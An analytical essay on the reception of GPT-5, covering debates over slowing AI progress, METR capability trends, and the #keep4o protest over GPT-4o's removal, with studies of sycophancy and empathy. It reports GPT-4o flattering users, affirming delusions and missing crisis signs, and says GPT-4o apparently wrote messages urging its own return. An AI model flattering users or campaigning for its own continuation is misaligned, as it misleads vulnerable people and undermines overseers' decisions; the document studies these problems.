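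All of these forecasts used a public model as a guide to what OpenAI could build. Altman said the company could release "much, much smarter models" but had aimed GPT-5 at affordability and everyday usefulness. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that chatbots were starting to level off while AI kept getting better at automating AI research, and that outsiders might find that progress harder to see.

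### The "Reverse DeepSeek Moment"

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many people that China had caught up with the United States. Mowshowitz thought R1 was an ordinary good model, well behind the best, and that a series of accidents had made it look better. Mowshowitz argued that similar accidents were now making GPT-5 look worse:

| | R1, January 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
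| Cost | A story about a $6 million model made it seem cheaper than it was | People assumed that OpenAI had spent far more than it had |
| First impression | An attractive app that showed the model's reasoning went viral | Complaints about usage limits, missing models and the broken router went viral |
| Style | The unfamiliar style made people overrate it | The style put people off, and many judged the fast model instead of GPT-5-Thinking |
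| Timing | It arrived at an ideal moment | It followed an Anthropic release, and o1 and o3 had already delivered the most impressive gains |
| Momentum | People thought China was surging ahead | People thought OpenAI was losing its lead |
| Stock market | Investors overreacted | Investors shrugged |

The name GPT-5 also raised expectations, and R1 had no equivalent handicap.

The entry on cost is open to dispute. One reader argued that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, and Greenblatt counted it among the training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Both claims fit Epoch AI's view of the base model if OpenAI spent the extra computing power on reinforcement learning. But in that case GPT-5 was a large investment that produced a modest improvement, which is closer to what the disappointed critics said.

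The comparison also explains only why first impressions were unreliable. Mowshowitz cited people who had compared models over longer periods as evidence that progress was fast. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently worked in the White House, judged that the advance from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Mowshowitz worried most about the effect on Washington. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy there, reported that many people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Mowshowitz feared that officials would stop preparing for AGI and loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, since chips matter less if AI is just another product. But he undercut this argument by pointing out that the administration had chosen months earlier to pursue market share for American chips, so by his own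 account GPT-5 gave officials a new talking point but did not change their policy.

### The case that AI was "hitting a wall"

Mowshowitz was responding mainly to a Financial Times article that asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said people had expected something totally new from GPT-5 and hadn't got it. Marcus called the model the central icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, and said the attempt had failed. The article also quoted Altman as saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better", but he added that the underlying models were still improving rapidly.

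Sayash Kapoor, then a researcher at Princeton, made a narrower argument. His team had found GPT-5 mid-tier across a range of tasks but quick and cost-effective, and he said AI companies were coming to accept that they were "building infrastructure for products". On this view, the test of GPT-5 is whether people can use it cheaply and reliably at work, and a model can pass that test without bringing AGI any closer.

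Mowshowitz replied that a company can sell products and pursue AGI at the same time, and that profits make AGI more likely by paying for research. His argument is the stronger one, since OpenAI said again during the launch that AGI was still its main goal. He was less convincing when he explained the test results by saying that Kapoor's team had used the routed version of GPT-5. He gave no evidence for that, and researchers usually run such tests through the developer interface, which had no router.

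### Progress since August 2025

GPT-5's trend has continued. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's next big coding model. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and on 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly the level at which METR had said it would start to worry. That is about four doublings in 15 months. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* cites, the figure would be only about ten hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI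 time horizons*, warns that equal multiples are not always equal progress, but the distortion he found is in tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and GPT-5 could already do longer ones. McAleer's remark about automated research has also held up well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research, although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

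This contradicts Marcus's conclusion, but Kapoor's has held up better. METR's update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but he said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Eleven days before METR's update, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he saw no clear bottleneck before AI can improve itself without human help, perhaps within a year, though he said the estimates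 could be wrong. Judgement may be one such bottleneck, given the models' weak results on tasks that require it.

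## Why did users want GPT-4o back, and should OpenAI have restored it?

The angriest reactions to GPT-5 were about the loss of GPT-4o, which thousands of people wanted back, and had little to do with GPT-5's test scores. Mowshowitz thought these users missed GPT-4o's flattery, but many of them said they had lost a creative partner or a friend, and that OpenAI had given them no say.

### Removal, return and retirement

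According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI gave no warning. Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) explained that GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and that old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Only developers, who paid for GPT-4o through a separate interface, kept it. During the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a eulogy for the outgoing models to show how much better GPT-5 wrote.

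The protest started within hours, on Reddit and under the hashtag #keep4o on X. Altman wrote on Reddit around noon California time on 8 August that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users, but no free users, had it in their menus again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

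In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman also admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work "was a mistake". He said OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some features of GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. He promised a warmer GPT-5 soon and, later, more ways to customise it.

In September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked, including the restored GPT-4o. The head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. On 11 August, Mowshowitz had suggested sending every conversation about self-harm to GPT-5-Thinking, because it did very well on OpenAI's self-harm tests. The protesters hated OpenAI's change, and in a press release #keep4o called it silent rerouting without notice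 or consent.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, chatbots that customers configure themselves, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A week before the retirement, the host of a live podcast told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were clearly something "we got to worry about more" (Fortune, 2026).

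### How OpenAI reduced the flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o far too sycophantic. When it trained GPT-5, it scored the model's replies in typical ChatGPT conversations for sycophancy and rewarded the less sycophantic ones. OpenAI expected this to work better than changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

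OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the fast GPT-5 model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. The system card lists the scores in the opposite order to the models, but a higher score means more sycophancy, so the lower one has to be GPT-5's. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

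The two measurements roughly agree, and both show large falls, but the falls are relative, so they don't show how much flattery was left in ordinary conversations. OpenAI was also grading GPT-5 on much the same quality it had rewarded in training. Mowshowitz raised this objection about the deception results.

A small outside test points the same way. Wyatt Walls, who often posts about testing language models, had DeepSeek's R1 write a fake proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He then asked several models to rate it out of 10, five times each, with their reasoning modes off. Mowshowitz quotes the averages:

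| Model | Average rating of the fake proof |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2 |

Walls later asked whether he should turn his posts about the test into a paper. GPT-4o rated the idea 7.5, GPT-5 rated it 6 and Opus rated it 3. A model can rate a bad proof generously because it is weak at mathematics or because it is flattering the user, and the test used only one proof and five attempts. Still, Anthropic's models also answered without extended reasoning, and they were much harsher. Mowshowitz concluded that the fast GPT-5 was still rather sycophantic when it mattered most. He advised people to use GPT-5-Thinking when they wanted an honest assessment.

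He also doubted the method, because a developer that penalises obvious flattery but still rewards a model for pleasing people can teach it to flatter them without their noticing. He wrote that people learn this too, and that subtler flattery is more dangerous. But he accepted that GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that making it subtler was a big improvement for now.

On the morning of the launch, Mowshowitz had made a broader complaint about a post in which OpenAI explained what it was optimising ChatGPT for. OpenAI said it wanted to help people live well, but also that it paid attention to whether they came back. It announced some fixes, including reminders to take a break. Mowshowitz thought they were good but called them patches, each aimed at a case where chasing approval had gone embarrassingly wrong. He wanted OpenAI to say that it would optimise for something else, and to explain how.

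Later research gives some support to the worry about subtler flattery. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. It found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. A developer using a test that checks only one reply, like Walls's, would miss them. This doesn't show that training had taught the models to hide their flattery.

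### The case for letting GPT-4o go

Mowshowitz had little sympathy for what the protesters wanted. He wrote that they "wanted their sycophant back". He found GPT-4o toxic, avoided talking to it, and would have been glad to see it gone.

Mowshowitz wished in theory that OpenAI had not brought GPT-4o back, but he thought the reaction left it little choice in practice. He was worried that the reaction had surprised OpenAI, because he thought the company should have known how users felt about its most popular model. He listed three causes of the backlash: people had no warning and no chance to try GPT-5 first, they liked GPT-4o's sycophancy, and GPT-5 was curt, probably in part to save money. He also kept reminding himself that he was not the target audience. When he compared pairs of answers from the two models, he chose GPT-5's 11 times and GPT-4o's nine times, and he usually hated both.

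Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the protest might be a good sign. He would expect such a reaction if OpenAI had made real progress against sycophancy and manipulation, and in that case he thought the company had chosen rightly. He also warned other developers against wanting their users' devotion. He wrote that users were falling in love with an "alien" rather than the brand, that the company planned to kill this alien in six months, and that one of those users might eventually attack the company's offices.

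The protest is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's hopeful reading. Users might have protested because the new model was less manipulative, but they might also have protested because it was duller, or because something they used every day was suddenly removed. GPT-4o was not the only model people mourned that month. On 2 August, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a mock funeral for Claude 3, which Anthropic had shut off two months after announcing its retirement.

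His warning about devotion was better supported. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said GPT-4o had clearly written quite a few of the messages he received asking for its return. He found this "hair raising", and Mowshowitz agreed. In November 2025, Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post, but Mowshowitz had quoted it, as Wu notes.

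There was also evidence of harm to some users. The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to someone who seemed to believe them. People choose which conversations to post, so the sample cannot show how common the problem was. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

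### What the users said

Many protesters denied that they missed GPT-4o's praise. One Reddit user, whom Willison quotes, did not need a professional coding model and relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance. GPT-5 felt different enough in those areas to affect the user's ability to work. Another person used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. People like this had spent months learning the model's quirks and building routines around them that did not transfer to GPT-5.

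For others the loss was personal. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. A user on X said it had kept them calm during rocket attacks. Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", even though ChatGPT still had the same name and appearance.

Some of the anger was about having no choice. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and says the child doesn't know what it wants. Others considered the ability to choose a model part of what they had paid for.

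Mowshowitz dismissed some of this too quickly. When a Reddit user said that people wanted GPT-4o for creative work and not for its "glazing", he answered "Uh huh" and pointed to protesters who said things like "I lost my only friend overnight". Such comments are good evidence that people valued GPT-4o's companionship, but they don't show that people wanted flattery. A chatbot can comfort someone after a bad day without telling them that their proof of the Hodge conjecture is correct. GPT-4o often did both, so people who valued the comfort had to accept the flattery too.

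### What the protest posts show

Several researchers have studied the protest by sorting social media posts. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two people coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, roughly twice the share that expressed practical dependence on it (about 13%), and 6% expressed both. Nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of the study's ten codes.

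Lai also asked why private disappointment became a campaign. Lai used word lists to find posts that described a loss of choice and posts that demanded rights, consent or a say in OpenAI's decisions. Of the posts that described a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Lai found no such link between loss of choice and the language of grief or friendship.

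This result is suggestive, but Lai's conclusion that the loss of choice was a "key catalyst" is too strong. Most of the effect comes from 31 posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", of which 16 also talked about rights. In the 41 posts that described a loss of choice more mildly, rights language was no more common than usual. Saying that a company forced something on you is already close to complaining about your rights, so the two measures partly overlap. Lai cautions that the study cannot establish causes.

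Wu worked on a much larger scale, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
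| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 11.4% |

No single motive dominated. When protesters made specific demands, they asked OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions slightly more often than they asked for GPT-4o back. These results are provisional because GPT-4o mini coded the posts, and Wu has so far checked only its coding of protesters' reasons. In that check, on a sample of 200 posts, one human coder agreed moderately to well with a panel of five models.

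In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days and found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But the sample was small, one person chose and coded it with help from GPT-5-Thinking, and almost a third of the English posts were jokes, memes or otherwise unclassifiable. Differences in who posts on X in each country could also explain some of the gap. Still, a study of English posts alone may understate how attached users elsewhere were.

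These findings don't describe ordinary ChatGPT users. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to post under #keep4o, while the most committed protesters posted repeatedly. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, about ten posts each, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The posts also don't show whether Mowshowitz was right about flattery, because few people would say they missed it, and those who enjoyed it might sincerely call it warmth.

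### Had ChatGPT become less empathetic?

Testing the models directly avoids that problem. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They repeated each conversation five times per model, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

The average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, but the models differed on safety. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. In one conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm and was in acute distress, GPT-4o's average for recognising the danger dropped to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was more careful about giving advice, scoring 9.70 to GPT-5-mini's 9.28, and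 the gap was widest in a conversation about panic attacks.

The safety findings are stronger evidence for Mowshowitz's dislike of GPT-4o than the empathy finding is against the protesters. Keeman and Keeman did not test the fast GPT-5 model that had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. They instructed every model to be warm, which would hide any difference in their default warmth. All the empathy averages were close to 9, leaving little room for one model to stand out. The judging software belongs to Michael Keeman's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians.

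*FIGS* offers a better reason to take the complaints of coldness seriously. It tested the eight models again with an instruction to put accuracy first. GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophantic failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the models also withheld warranted support more often. GPT-6-Astra's rate of this failure rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini's rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Training may not have changed GPT-5 in the way the instruction changed these models. But the result makes it plausible that OpenAI removed some deserved warmth along with the flattery, and that Mowshowitz and the protesters were each describing part of the same change.

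### Whether OpenAI should have given in

At the launch, OpenAI presented the removal of GPT-4o as a way to simplify the menu, and Mowshowitz noted that supporting fewer models was also cheaper. Altman's posts during the launch presentation didn't mention that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. Mowshowitz guessed that ordinary customers didn't see why sycophancy was bad, and that Altman didn't want to remind anyone of the problem. Mowshowitz's wish that OpenAI had stood its ground assumes that the company was defending a principle, but the reason it gave was simplicity, which is a poor reason to cut people off overnight from something they use for work or comfort.

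Refusing to restore GPT-4o would also have had risks. The commentator xl8harder pointed out that people with an unhealthy attachment to it would dislike any model that stopped encouraging their delusions. If OpenAI turned them away, they might move to a more exploitative company, or somebody might train an open model to imitate GPT-4o.

OpenAI was right to restore GPT-4o, but it should have announced an end date when it did. That would have given people time to adapt without committing the company to indefinitely offering a model it knew had failed some vulnerable users. Restoring it only for subscribers is harder to defend, because paying for GPT-4o did not make it safer, and free users also needed time to adjust.

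OpenAI handled the final retirement only slightly better. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. Mowshowitz had put them at about 2% of all users in August 2025. If that was still true, about one in 20 of them chose GPT-4o on a given day.

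Fifteen days is also hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of plenty of notice. Platformer had argued in August that people should get at least several months. Users protested again despite the notice, and there were more #keep4o posts around the February retirement than at the August peak. Lack of warning therefore cannot explain the whole protest, although by then the campaigners were organised and knew that protesting had worked before.
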